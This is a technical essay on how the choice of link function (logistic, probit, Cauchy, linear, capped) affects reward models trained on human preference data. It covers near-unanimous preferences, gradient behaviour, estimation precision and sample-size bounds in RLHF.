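If one unit is the reward difference between an even split and a 75% preference under each link, moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 2.1 units under the logistic link, 1.1 under the probit link, 0.04 under the linear link and 286 under the Cauchy link. Moving from 99% to 100% adds 0.04 units under the linear link, but no finite reward difference reaches 100% under the other three.

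These gaps don't depend much on the choice of 75% as the unit. Scaling the curves to have the same slope at an even split would make the probit distance at 99% agreement 81% of the logistic one, compared with 82% in the table. The linear distance would be 43% instead of 47%, and the Cauchy distance 8.8 times as large instead of 7.6.

Beyond the table, each further tenfold cut in the share of dissenters adds about 2.1 units to the reward distance under the logistic link. Under the probit link, each cut adds a little less than the one before, and the step from 99.9% to 99.99% agreement adds 0.9 units. Under the Cauchy link, each cut multiplies the distance by about ten. Under the linear link, the distance never needs to exceed 2 units.

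The distances between rewards affect training because the policy maximises average reward. Take a very poor response B, a decent response M that people prefer to B 75% of the time, and an excellent response A that they prefer to B 99% of the time. Scale the rewards under each link so that B gets 0 and M gets 1. A policy that always produces M then averages 1. A policy that produces A half the time and B the other half averages 2.09 under the logistic link, 1.72 under the probit, 15.9 under the Cauchy and 0.98 under the linear. The erratic policy therefore scores higher under three of the links, and the consistent one scores slightly higher under the linear link, even though the order of the responses and their vote shares against B are the same under all four.

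The links predict different rates at which people would prefer A to M, so a developer could test them with the chain rule. Without that comparison, the choice of link determines which policy looks better.

### When a small change in one preference changes another

The chain rule also shows how an error in one vote share spreads to pairs that nobody has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli studied this for links in general. Let p12 be the probability that people prefer A to B, p23 the probability that they prefer B to C, and p13 the resulting prediction for A over C. Differentiating the chain rule gives

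∂p13/∂p12 = F′(d12 + d23) / F′(d12),

where F′ is the slope of the link, and d12 and d23 are the reward differences for the two known pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli call p13 M-sensitive to p12 when the size of this ratio exceeds M.

The ratio becomes large when A and C both beat B by a wide margin, or both lose to B by a wide margin. The link is then almost flat at d12, so a tiny change in p12 corresponds to a large change in reward. But d12 and d23 are large with opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, and the prediction for A over C falls on the steep middle of the curve.

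As printed, their theorem states that for any number M, there is a fixed p23 at which the sensitivity exceeds M for every p12 above some threshold. This is false for the Cauchy link, which satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, because its sensitivity tends to 1 as p12 approaches 1 with p23 fixed. In the proof, p23 depends on p12, so the proof supports the slightly weaker claim that for each p12 above some threshold, there is a p23 at which the sensitivity exceeds M. That claim holds for the logistic, probit and Cauchy links. The linear link falls outside the theorem because it stops increasing at d = 1. Its sensitivity is exactly 1 wherever its predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1.

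For the Bradley-Terry model, the prediction is

p13 = 1 / (1 + (1 − p12)(1 − p23) / (p12 · p23)).

The sensitivity of p13 to p12 simplifies to p13(1 − p13) / (p12(1 − p12)). Xu and Kankanhalli also derive the area of the region where this sensitivity exceeds M, on a square with sides p12 and p23. It is 7.4% of the square for M = 2 and 0.3% for M = 10, and they describe these regions as not negligible even for fairly large M. The area treats every combination of the two probabilities as equally likely, so whether they are right depends on the data.

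Xu and Kankanhalli's first example starts from a dataset in which 99% of people prefer A to B and 2% prefer B to C. Two trained models both learn the 2% correctly, but one learns 99.99% for A over B and the other learns 98.01%. The published version of the paper gives the models' Bradley-Terry predictions for A over C as about 0.96 and 0.50, but the paper's formula gives 0.995 for the first. The odds are 9,999 to 1 for A over B and 1 to 49 for B over C, so the odds of A over C are 9,999/49, or about 204 to 1. With this correction, the effect is slightly larger than the paper reports.

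The table repeats the example for all four links, with B over C fixed at 2%.

| Link | Prediction for A over C if A over B is 98.01% | If it is 99% | If it is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50.1% | 66.9% | 99.5% |
| Probit | 50.1% | 60.7% | 95.2% |
| Linear | 50.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Cauchy | 52.5% | 98.0% | 99.99% |

A change of two percentage points in the known share moves the logistic prediction by 49 points, the probit prediction by 45 and the linear prediction by two. At the dataset's value of 99%, the sensitivity is 22 for the logistic link and 14 for the probit. For the Cauchy link it is 4 at 99% but about 250 at 98.01%, where A and C have almost equal rewards. The sensitivity at one value of the known share can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a larger error.

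### The dog, cat and bird experiment

A language model trained on preferences needn't follow the formula for a preference model, so Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the instability also appears in practice. They built datasets of questions asking which of two animals the model would prefer, with each pair drawn from a dog, a cat and a bird. In each question, one animal was the chosen answer and the other was the rejected answer.

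In each dataset, animal 1 beat animal 2 in 99% of their comparisons. The share of comparisons in which animal 2 beat animal 3 varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared animals 1 and 3. The researchers used all six orderings of the animals, in case the model was already biased towards one of them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds. They then asked each trained model the questions about the remaining pairs 200 times and counted its answers.

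The learned preferences moved from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the training data. Models that agreed on one pair could differ widely on another. A second language model, zephyr-7b-alpha, gave similar results. When Xu and Kankanhalli repeated the Llama experiment with animals 1 and 2 evenly matched, this sensitivity was less prominent, as their theory predicts.

The results fit the Bradley-Terry formula less well than they fit the general idea. With animal 1 at 99% over animal 2, the formula predicts that preference for animal 1 over animal 3 rises from 0% to 84% as the share for animal 2 over animal 3 goes from 0% to 5%. Those are neighbouring settings, so the experiment has no data on the part of the curve where most of the predicted change occurs.

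Xu and Kankanhalli also acknowledge that some of the large changes occurred outside the regions that are sensitive under their formula. They suggest that biases in the language models and difficulties in optimisation may be responsible, and leave the question to later work. They argue that this doesn't contradict their conclusions, because their analysis concerns a model's final probabilities, however it was trained. But if the models' answers had followed a single logistic scale, changes in their preferences would have matched the formula. Either the answers didn't follow such a scale, or training had already exaggerated small changes in the data before any inference from one pair to another.

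DPO can cause this kind of exaggeration. Its logistic link applies to β times the log-ratio margin ρ, whereas the experiment counted generated answers. If the original model was evenly split, then at the experiment's setting of β = 0.1, a 60% preference in the data corresponds to about 98% of generated answers at the optimum. The counted answers can therefore jump even when no pair is near-unanimous. The experiment is good evidence that these models can change their preferences abruptly, but much weaker evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula explains where they do so.

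### Strong preferences in existing reward models

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for strong predicted preferences in two existing reward models. They ran both on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a dataset of conversations with a chosen and a rejected reply. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen reply a probability of at least 99% on 21% of the pairs. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so on 2%.

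The spread of the scores helps explain how two models can differ so much on the same data. If scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the predicted probabilities for random pairs cluster around 50% when σ² is at most 1. Above that, they form two clusters, which move towards 0% and 100% as σ² grows.

The authors take the counts as evidence that strong preferences are fairly common in real datasets, but the counts measure the models' scores, not human agreement. The Nemotron model also gave the reply that the labeller rejected a probability above 95% on 1,184 pairs. It gave the chosen reply a probability that high on at most 3,369 pairs. At least 26% of its predictions above 95% therefore disagreed with the label, while the logistic interpretation allows no more than 5%. Its scores on this dataset are much too far apart to serve as logistic rewards.

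Their last demonstration uses the Nemotron model's scores for four replies to someone asking for a poison that would make a person ill without killing them. One refusal asks why the person wants to know, and a second adds that the assistant isn't sure it wants to answer. The model predicts that people would prefer the first refusal to a long harmful reply 99.9% of the time and to a short harmful reply 95.3% of the time. For the second refusal, the predictions are 98.2% and 43.8%, so a small rewording makes the refusal lose to the short harmful reply.

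Xu and Kankanhalli attribute this to strong preferences, but the scores suggest a simpler explanation. The mistake is that the model scores two refusals with nearly the same meaning about 3.3 units of reward apart. If someone compared them directly, the model would predict a 96% preference for the first. Comparing each with the long harmful reply hides this gap, because at the flat end of the logistic curve 3.3 units change the predicted preference by less than two percentage points.

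### Robustness against strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either represent near-unanimous preferences and accept less robust predictions, or weaken those preferences to make the predictions more stable. They suggest the first option for models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and the second for general-purpose models.

In their example with A, B and C, suppose a developer replaces every share above 95% with 95% and every share below 5% with 5%. A then beats B 95% of the time in all three versions, and B beats C 5% of the time, so the logistic prediction for A over C is always 50%. Small errors in the shares no longer change the prediction, but it also no longer shows that A is better than C. With the original shares of 99% and 2%, the prediction was 67%. This trade-off applies when the link and the set of comparisons are fixed.

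Switching to the linear link has a similar drawback. Its prediction moves by only two points, which is an advantage if the change in the known share was an error. But suppose people follow the logistic link and prefer A to B 99.99% of the time. Then 99.5% of them would prefer A to C, and the linear prediction of 52% is badly wrong. A steep response is correct when the link is correct and the known shares are accurate, but it makes predictions unreliable when the shares are uncertain, as they usually are near unanimity.

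Developers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing different comparisons. Suppose labellers compare A and C with a middling response D instead of the very poor B. If A beats D 75% of the time and C beats D 60% of the time, the logistic prediction for A over C is again 67%. But an error of one percentage point in A's win rate against D changes the prediction by about 1.2 points, compared with about 22 points for the same error in A's win rate against B. If labellers compare A and C directly, developers don't need to infer the preference from comparisons with a third response. The trade-off is therefore most severe in datasets that mainly pair good responses with very bad ones.

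Xu and Kankanhalli propose another change to the data, in which people rank three or more responses at once. They model the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. They prove that its sensitive regions are smaller than those for pairs, though they note that longer rankings cost more to collect. But the proof compares the probability of a whole ranking with the probability of a single preference. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair still has the same logistic probability for given scores, so one pairwise preference is as sensitive to another as it is under Bradley-Terry. Rankings may still help because they make labellers compare the good responses with each other.

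## Gradients and estimates when nearly everyone agrees

A reward model learns its scores by gradient descent. For one comparison, the loss is −log F(d), where F is the link, and its derivative is −F′(d)/F(d). The size of this derivative determines how strongly the comparison pushes the two scores apart. The links give similar values for contested pairs but very different ones for near-unanimous pairs.

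### The gradient under each link

The logistic curve has slope σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so dividing by σ(d) leaves 1 − σ(d), the probability the model gave to the opposite vote. For the two explanations of the blue sky, where d = 0.8, a vote for Response 1 has a gradient of 0.31 and a vote for Response 2 has a gradient of 0.69.

For the probit link, the gradient is φ(d)/Φ(d), where φ is the normal density. When d is very negative, Φ(d) is close to φ(d)/|d|, so the gradient is close to |d|. The Cauchy curve has slope 1/(π(1 + d²)), and its lower tail is close to 1/(π|d|), so its gradient is close to 1/|d|.

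| Link | Gradient size | Large d, scores agree with the label | Large d, scores contradict the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 − σ(d) | fades like exp(−d) | approaches 1 |
| Probit | φ(d)/Φ(d) | fades like exp(−d²/2) | grows like \|d\| |
| Cauchy | 1/[(1 + d²)(π/2 + arctan d)] | fades like 1/d² | falls like 1/\|d\| |
| Linear | 1/(1 + d) | 1/2 just below d = 1, then 0 | infinite at d = −1, undefined beyond |

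These formulas use each link's own units. The next table uses the common scale, on which a difference of 1 means a 75% preference. Negative values mean the scores contradict the label.

| Reward difference | Logistic | Probit | Cauchy | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.09 | 2.03 | 0.24 | undefined |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
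| 4 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0 |

Between −1 and 1 the logistic and probit gradients differ by less than 5%. At −4 the probit gradient is nearly twice the logistic one and more than eight times the Cauchy one.

### One mislabelled pair

Suppose a labeller clicks the wrong button and records a page of random characters as better than the child-friendly explanation. The reward model scores the explanation 5 units higher, so d = −5. The logistic gradient is 0.993 and the probit gradient is 5.19, which suggests that the mistake has about five times as much influence under the probit link.

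Much of that gap comes from the units. A reward difference of 5 implies one dissenter in 149 under the logistic link and one in 3.5 million under the probit link. When the scales are matched at 75% agreement, a logistic difference of −5 becomes a probit difference of −3.07. The probit gradient at that point is 3.35 per probit unit, or 2.06 per logistic unit, so the mistake has about twice as much influence as under the logistic link. The Cauchy gradient at the same point is 0.19 per logistic unit, about a fifth of the logistic gradient.

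Correctly labelled pairs push in the opposite direction, but each has only a small gradient once the scores match its label. If all the pairs affect the network's parameters equally, offsetting this one mistake takes 148 correct pairs at the same distance under the logistic link, about 930 under the probit link and 14 under the Cauchy link.

The Cauchy link tolerates mistaken labels because its gradient is small when a label strongly contradicts the model. The gradient is just as small when the label is right and the model is badly wrong, so training corrects the error slowly. The Cauchy loss is also not convex in d, whereas the logistic and probit losses are, so gradient descent can settle on scores that fit the votes less well than others would. Adding a lapse rate to the logistic link also makes the gradient fade on badly contradicted labels, and it has the same drawback.

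Under the linear link, a vote against an item that leads by 1 or more has zero probability, so a single such vote can change the estimates sharply. Suppose 90 of 100 labellers prefer A to B, and 90 of 100 prefer B to C. The fitted difference is 0.8 for each pair, which puts A ahead of C by 1.6. Then one more labeller compares A with C and picks C. Any scores that put A ahead of C by 1 or more now give the whole dataset a likelihood of zero. The best remaining scores put A less than 1 ahead of C, which lowers the fitted share for A over B from 90% to 74%. Under the logistic link, the same vote lowers it to 89%.

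The problem is worse in a neural network, because an ordinary training step can move a pair's d below −1, where the loss is infinite and there is no gradient to correct it. A squared loss avoids this failure because it never takes the logarithm of zero.

### Unanimous votes have no finite estimate

If all 100 labellers choose the child-friendly explanation over the random characters, the likelihood is F(d)¹⁰⁰. The logistic, probit and Cauchy links approach 1 but never reach it, so no finite d maximises the likelihood. The linear link equals 1 for every d ≥ 1, so all of those values maximise it equally.

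The same thing can happen in a dataset with no obvious unanimous pair. L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for finite maximum-likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model in 1957, and *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) restates it. For every division of the items into two nonempty groups, some item in the second group must beat some item in the first at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

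Hunter also explains why the condition is necessary. If group A wins every comparison with group B, the likelihood rises each time the strength of everything in group A is doubled. Each doubling adds 0.69 to every reward score in group A. For example, labellers might disagree about two good explanations and about two bad ones, but always prefer a good explanation to a bad one. The votes then determine the difference within each group but put no upper limit on the gap between the groups.

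*Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) treats whether the likelihood has a unique maximum as an essential question for such models in general, because without one there are no estimates for ranking the items. The doubling argument requires only that the link keep increasing, so it also applies to the probit and Cauchy links.

Psychometricians met this problem early, because Thurstone's method converts each vote share into a normal score and a share of 100% has no finite normal score. They have several ways round it:

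- leave the pair out and estimate its difference from other pairs
- replace a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of votes
- add half a vote to each side
- put a prior distribution on the rewards, so that very large differences start out improbable.

Each remedy gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends on the remedy as well as the votes. Adding half a vote to each side, for example, gives a logistic difference of log(2n + 1) for n unanimous votes, which is 3.0 for 10 votes, 5.3 for 100 and 7.6 for 1,000. The estimate grows with the number of votes even though every poll is unanimous.

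Preference data for language models almost always violate Ford's condition. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with data from a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, each vote would therefore imply an infinite difference between the two responses' scores.

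Using a shared network only partly prevents estimates from growing without limit. In the simplest case, the network describes each response by a fixed list of numbers h, and the reward is a weighted sum w·h. Fitting w is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973. Statisticians call such data separable if some w gives the chosen response the higher reward in every pair. Doubling that w doubles every reward difference d and raises the likelihood, so again there is no finite best estimate. A large network can adjust h as well as w, which makes it easier to order every training pair correctly, and with one vote per pair, no pair has conflicting votes to prevent this.

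### How scores drift upward in training

On separable data, gradient descent keeps moving the score towards infinity without reaching it. The speed depends on how quickly the link's gradient shrinks. If d is the only adjustable quantity, starts at 0, and every vote favours a positive d, then with small steps d grows at the rate F′(d)/F(d) per unit of training time t, where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The table gives d in each link's own units.

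| Training time t | Logistic | Probit | Cauchy | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 99 | 1 |
| Growth for large t | log t | √(2 log t) | (3t/π)^(1/3) | stops at 1 |

Under the logistic link, the predicted share of dissenters is roughly 1/t, where t is training time. Training a thousand times longer changes the prediction from one dissenter in a thousand to one in a million, with no new votes. The drift is slow, but the resulting reward difference reflects how long training lasted more than how strongly people felt. Developers limit the drift by stopping training early and penalising large weights, but both practices make the reward scale depend on the training settings.

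The scores can also grow through the network's internal representations. In a neural reward model, h is the hidden state that the last layer turns into a score. The gap between two scores widens if w gets longer or if the two hidden states move apart. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that Bradley-Terry training spreads out the lengths of hidden states too much, and that this is the main reason reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. On new prompts, their ordinary Bradley-Terry model's rankings agreed with those of a reference reward model with a Kendall's τ of 0.705. This fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data.

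Their remedy adds a penalty when the rewards in a training batch don't sum to zero. The penalty is meant to prevent extreme scores, but it doesn't directly limit d, because a pair scored +10 and −10 already sums to zero. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, increasing the penalty from zero to its highest setting raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on the easiest pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%.

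Hong and colleagues also tried a hinge loss, which puts a hard limit on the growth of d. It sometimes did better than the Bradley-Terry loss on unfamiliar responses. Explicitly normalising the scores did worse in every test, so removing all information about the length of the hidden state doesn't seem to be a good solution.

### Similar and dissimilar responses

Two pairs with the same d can have very different effects on the network. The gradient on the last layer's weights is (1 − σ(d))·Δ, where Δ is the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. Its size is therefore 1 − σ(d) multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive this product in *When Distance Distracts* and argue that the distance distorts learning. Under another link function F, F′(d)/F(d) replaces 1 − σ(d), and the distance factor is unchanged.

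The distance between a pair's hidden states has an even stronger effect on the scores. If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step with learning rate η adds η(1 − σ(d))·Δ to w. Since d = w·Δ, the step changes d by η(1 − σ(d)) times the squared distance between the hidden states. At the same starting d, the change is 25 times as large for a pair whose hidden states are five times as far apart.

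Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees can have very different or very similar hidden states. Xie and colleagues compare two pairs in which the better response is clear. One contains a refusal of a harmful request and an answer that complies, and the other contains a correct piece of code and a nearly identical one with a logical error. The refusal and the harmful answer have very different hidden states, but the two pieces of code have similar ones, so the gradient is weak on the code pair, which the model has difficulty distinguishing.

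For the rest of the network, their formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient, under the assumption that the hidden states vary smoothly with the parameters. So they also measured gradients on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same d, the gradient rose steadily with distance. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the four categories.

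The NormBT method divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states and multiplies it by a running average of that distance. In tests on two language models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons, it beat the Bradley-Terry loss in all four combinations, by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning and 1.2 to 1.7 points on average. Scores in other categories changed little, and a few fell slightly.

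Comparisons with other methods make the cause of NormBT's improvement less certain. In the setting that compared several methods, the Bradley-Terry loss scored 75.4% on reasoning and NormBT scored 80.7%. Gradient clipping alone, which limits the size of any training step, scored 78.0%. Clipping therefore achieves about half of the improvement without correcting the balance between pairs. The sum-to-zero penalty gave no overall gain in the same setting. NormBT also does not prevent 1 − σ(d) from fading, and it removes only one of the two powers of distance from the change in d, so d still changes more for pairs with dissimilar responses than for pairs with similar ones.

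### How much a one-sided pair reveals

Even a perfectly trained model can estimate d only as precisely as the votes allow. The usual measure is the Fisher information, which for a single comparison is

I(d) = F′(d)² / [F(d)(1 − F(d))].

With n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n·I(d)). For the logistic link, I(d) simplifies to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more popular answer. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.06 for an evenly split pair and 0.32 for one split 99 to 1.

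At β = 0.1, an error of one standard error (0.32) in a difference of 4.6 changes the policy's odds between the two responses by a factor of 24, because the policy multiplies odds by exp(d/β). A 99.9% pair is harder to measure. About 37% of polls with 1,000 voters would contain no dissenting votes, and the estimate would then be infinite.

The loss of precision is not the same under every link. This table gives standard errors for 1,000 comparisons on the common scale.

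| Agreement | Logistic | Probit | Linear | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 10.0 |

Under the linear link, estimates become more precise near unanimity, because vote shares near 100% vary less between samples while the link's slope stays the same. Under the other three links, the slope shrinks faster than the sampling variation, so estimates become less precise. The linear link's gain in precision depends on that link being correct.

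Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for neural reward models. In their bound, the error in a predicted reward difference equals the error in the predicted probability multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(p(1 − p)). This factor is 4 for an even split and 101 when one response is preferred 99% of the time. They conclude that the responses being compared should be fairly close in reward.

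Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend the opposite. They train an initial reward model, keep the pairs with the largest score differences and train again on those. They argue that most datasets record one vote as if everyone agreed, which is closer to the truth when agreement is high.

The paper's formula for the resulting error in the loss needs a correction. For each pair, the loss computed from a vote for the favourite differs from the loss averaged over all possible votes by (1 − p)·d. The paper averages the squares of 1 − p and d separately, as if they were unrelated, although it defines p as σ(d). If the two are kept as a product, the error is zero at d = 0, where votes are evenly split, greatest at about d = 1.3, where agreement is 78%, and small again for large d, where nearly everyone agrees.

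Lin and colleagues' relabelling experiment is more direct evidence. GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. They also report that models trained on the selected pairs had better "calibrated accuracy", but that measure uses the reward model's own score differences, so it can rise just because the scores have spread out.

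The two recommendations serve different purposes. A single vote on a one-sided pair reliably shows which response is better, but it is poor evidence of how much better. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is enough for some uses, such as generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and estimating that requires comparisons between responses of similar quality.

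### Why sample-size bounds grow exponentially

When the logistic difference d is large, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−d), so the number of comparisons needed to estimate d with a given precision grows like exp(d). A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 comparisons at an even split, about 1,100 at 90% agreement, 10,100 at 99% and 100,100 at 99.9%.

The same exponential appears in the theory of online RLHF, where a system collects new comparisons as its policy improves. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the way theorists bound the error in reward. They first bound the error in predicted preferences, then divide by the slope of the link. At the largest possible reward difference, R_max, the logistic slope is about exp(−R_max), so an R_max of 10 multiplies the bound by about 22,000. Earlier researchers had suspected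 that no algorithm could avoid this dependence.

This growth is a property of the logistic tail. Dividing by the slope would give a factor that grows like exp(d²/2) for the probit link and only like d² for the Cauchy link, and that is always 2 for the linear link. But the Cauchy link doesn't make near-unanimous pairs easier to measure, because it needs a much larger d to represent the same level of agreement.

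Comparing two good responses directly distinguishes them better than comparing each with a much worse one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, one of which is far worse than the others. If the rewards are 0, 8 and 10, the two good responses beat the bad one 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so comparisons with the bad response hardly distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better of the two wins 88% of the time.

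Li and Yan prove that an algorithm that always compares its latest response with one from a fixed reference policy can get stuck in this way. If the reference policy almost always produces the bad response, the algorithm can remain short of the best policy for about exp(10)/2 rounds, or roughly 11,000. The proof guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64, so the example shows that an exponential delay can occur but not that it is common.

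Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail too. In another of their examples, an existing algorithm keeps comparing two equally poor responses and almost never samples the best one. The time it takes to sample the best one grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by β. This delay comes from the exponential in the policy formula, not from the flat end of the link.

Both 2025 papers avoid the problem by letting the opponent improve along with the policy. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, works in stages:

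1. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent and trains a new policy to win comparisons against it.
2. It makes the trained policy the next opponent.
3. It repeats this for about R_max stages, each of which improves the opponent's reward by at least a roughly constant amount while a large gap remains.

Once the policy's response leads the opponent's by at most 1 unit of reward, any much better response would win noticeably more often. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in reward is then at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The number of comparisons needed grows with the seventh power of R_max instead of exponentially. Their result assumes that the KL penalty weakens as the number of rounds increases.

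If we ignore the other factors in the bounds, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.5, which corresponds to one dissenter in two billion. If the older bound contains exp(2·R_max), as it would if the number of comparisons grows with the square of the error factor, the threshold falls to about 6.6, or 99.86% agreement. Both bounds are upper limits on the number of comparisons needed, so the algorithm with the smaller bound may not use fewer comparisons in practice.

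Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the previous round's policy. Their bound on the total shortfall is polynomial in every parameter of the problem, including the reward range. But they prove it for a fixed list of possible responses with no prompts, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. A language model can produce far too many responses for this bound to be directly useful.

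*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) improves an earlier Bradley-Terry bound by removing its explicit dependence on a measure of how complex the set of possible reward functions is, but the new bound still grows exponentially in another problem parameter.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent directly, using repeated rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 in the second round to −0.02 in the third. When one response came from the original model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. The two third-round rewards are swapped in their table, but their main results and discussion support the order given here. The third-round win rates were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. A policy that already wins nine comparisons in ten can therefore improve its reward considerably with little change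 in win rate.

The full algorithm produced smaller gains over ordinary repeated DPO. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for DPO, as measured by the reward model that had supplied the training preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test with a different judge and a correction for response length, it scored 40.1%, compared with 36.1% for DPO.

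## Links that allow for careless answers

Under the logistic link, a large enough reward difference makes a vote for the worse response almost impossible. Labellers cast such votes anyway, because they misread a prompt, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. The capped link allows for these mistakes with a lapse rate ε, the share of random answers, and follows the logistic curve on the rest. Half of the random answers go to each response, so

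F(d) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(d).

### How a cap changes the fitted rewards

The cap limits the predicted probabilities, so it is easy to assume that it also keeps the rewards small. It does the opposite. Solving F(d) = p for d gives

d = log[(p − ε/2) / (1 − ε/2 − p)],

which grows with ε for any vote share above a half.

| Vote share | d with no lapses | d with ε = 0.02 | d with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
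| 69% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.92 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.16 | no finite value |

If some dissenting votes were accidents, the labellers' real preference was more one-sided than the vote, so the reward difference d has to be larger to match it. A 10% lapse rate accounts for all the dissent on a pair split 95 to 5, so no finite d is large enough. The same is true of a 96 to 4 split, for which the ordinary logistic link gives d = 3.18. Setting the lapse rate too high therefore produces infinite estimates even on pairs where some labellers disagreed.

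It is hard to tell from vote shares alone whether a link has a cap or just a heavy tail. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, the capped link with ε = 0.1 predicts that A beats C 94.7% of the time, and the Cauchy link predicts 94.9%. If C also beats a fourth response D 90% of the time, the predictions for A against D differ slightly more, at 95.0% for the capped link and 96.6% for the Cauchy link. Even if researchers knew the other shares exactly, they would need about 1,300 votes on A against D to tell these two predictions apart reliably.

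### Lapses in psychophysics and trembles in economics

Psychophysicists, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long had to deal with lapses. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the probability of a correct answer at stimulus intensity x as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

where F is an S-shaped curve, γ is the floor and 1 − λ is the ceiling. Setting both γ and λ to ε/2 gives the capped link.

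Their main example is a visual detection task with two possible answers and six blocks of 50 trials. The observer has answered the first 49 trials of the easiest block correctly, then blinks on the last one, has to guess, and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has no lapse rate, this one answer cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate λ can take any value from 0 to 0.06, the slope is 1.062, almost what it was before the blink. The mistake has so much influence because a curve close to 100% gives it a probability close to zero, and the logarithm of that probability is a very large negative number. When the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the only way to make the mistake more probable is to flatten the whole curve.

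In psychophysics, the experimenter knows the stimulus intensities and estimates the slope, so ignoring careless answers makes the estimated slope too shallow. Reward modelling fixes the slope and estimates the rewards, so the same mistake shrinks the estimated reward differences.

Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 datasets with true values of λ between 0 and 0.05. When they assumed no lapses, the estimated slope was up to 30% too low. Collecting more trials didn't reduce this bias, and with the largest datasets the 95% confidence interval often missed the true value. Fixing λ at a small positive number helped only when that number was within about 0.01 of the true λ. Since λ for a single observer ranged from 0 to 0.05 in one author's experiments, they recommend estimating it each time within tight limits. The estimate of λ is poor, because lapses are rare and show up only where performance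 is nearly perfect. Wichmann and Hill accept this because they want to estimate the slope, and a rough value of λ is enough to protect that estimate from bias.

Economists call the same kind of mistake a tremble. They needed a model of error because theories of choice between gambles rule out certain patterns of answers, and a single slip would refute a theory that did not allow for mistakes. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, criticised tests that counted the answers consistent with a theory and ignored systematic variation in the rest. They applied a maximum-likelihood method that also uses the inconsistent answers to 23 datasets. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a completely random decision and describe statistical tests for whether a dataset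 contains any.

Trembles seem to exist alongside other sources of variation. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted several models to two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices. One model added noise to the difference in value between two options, much as Thurstone's does. Another let a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next. The model that combined varying tastes with a tremble fitted best.

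### The 10% assumption in reward learning

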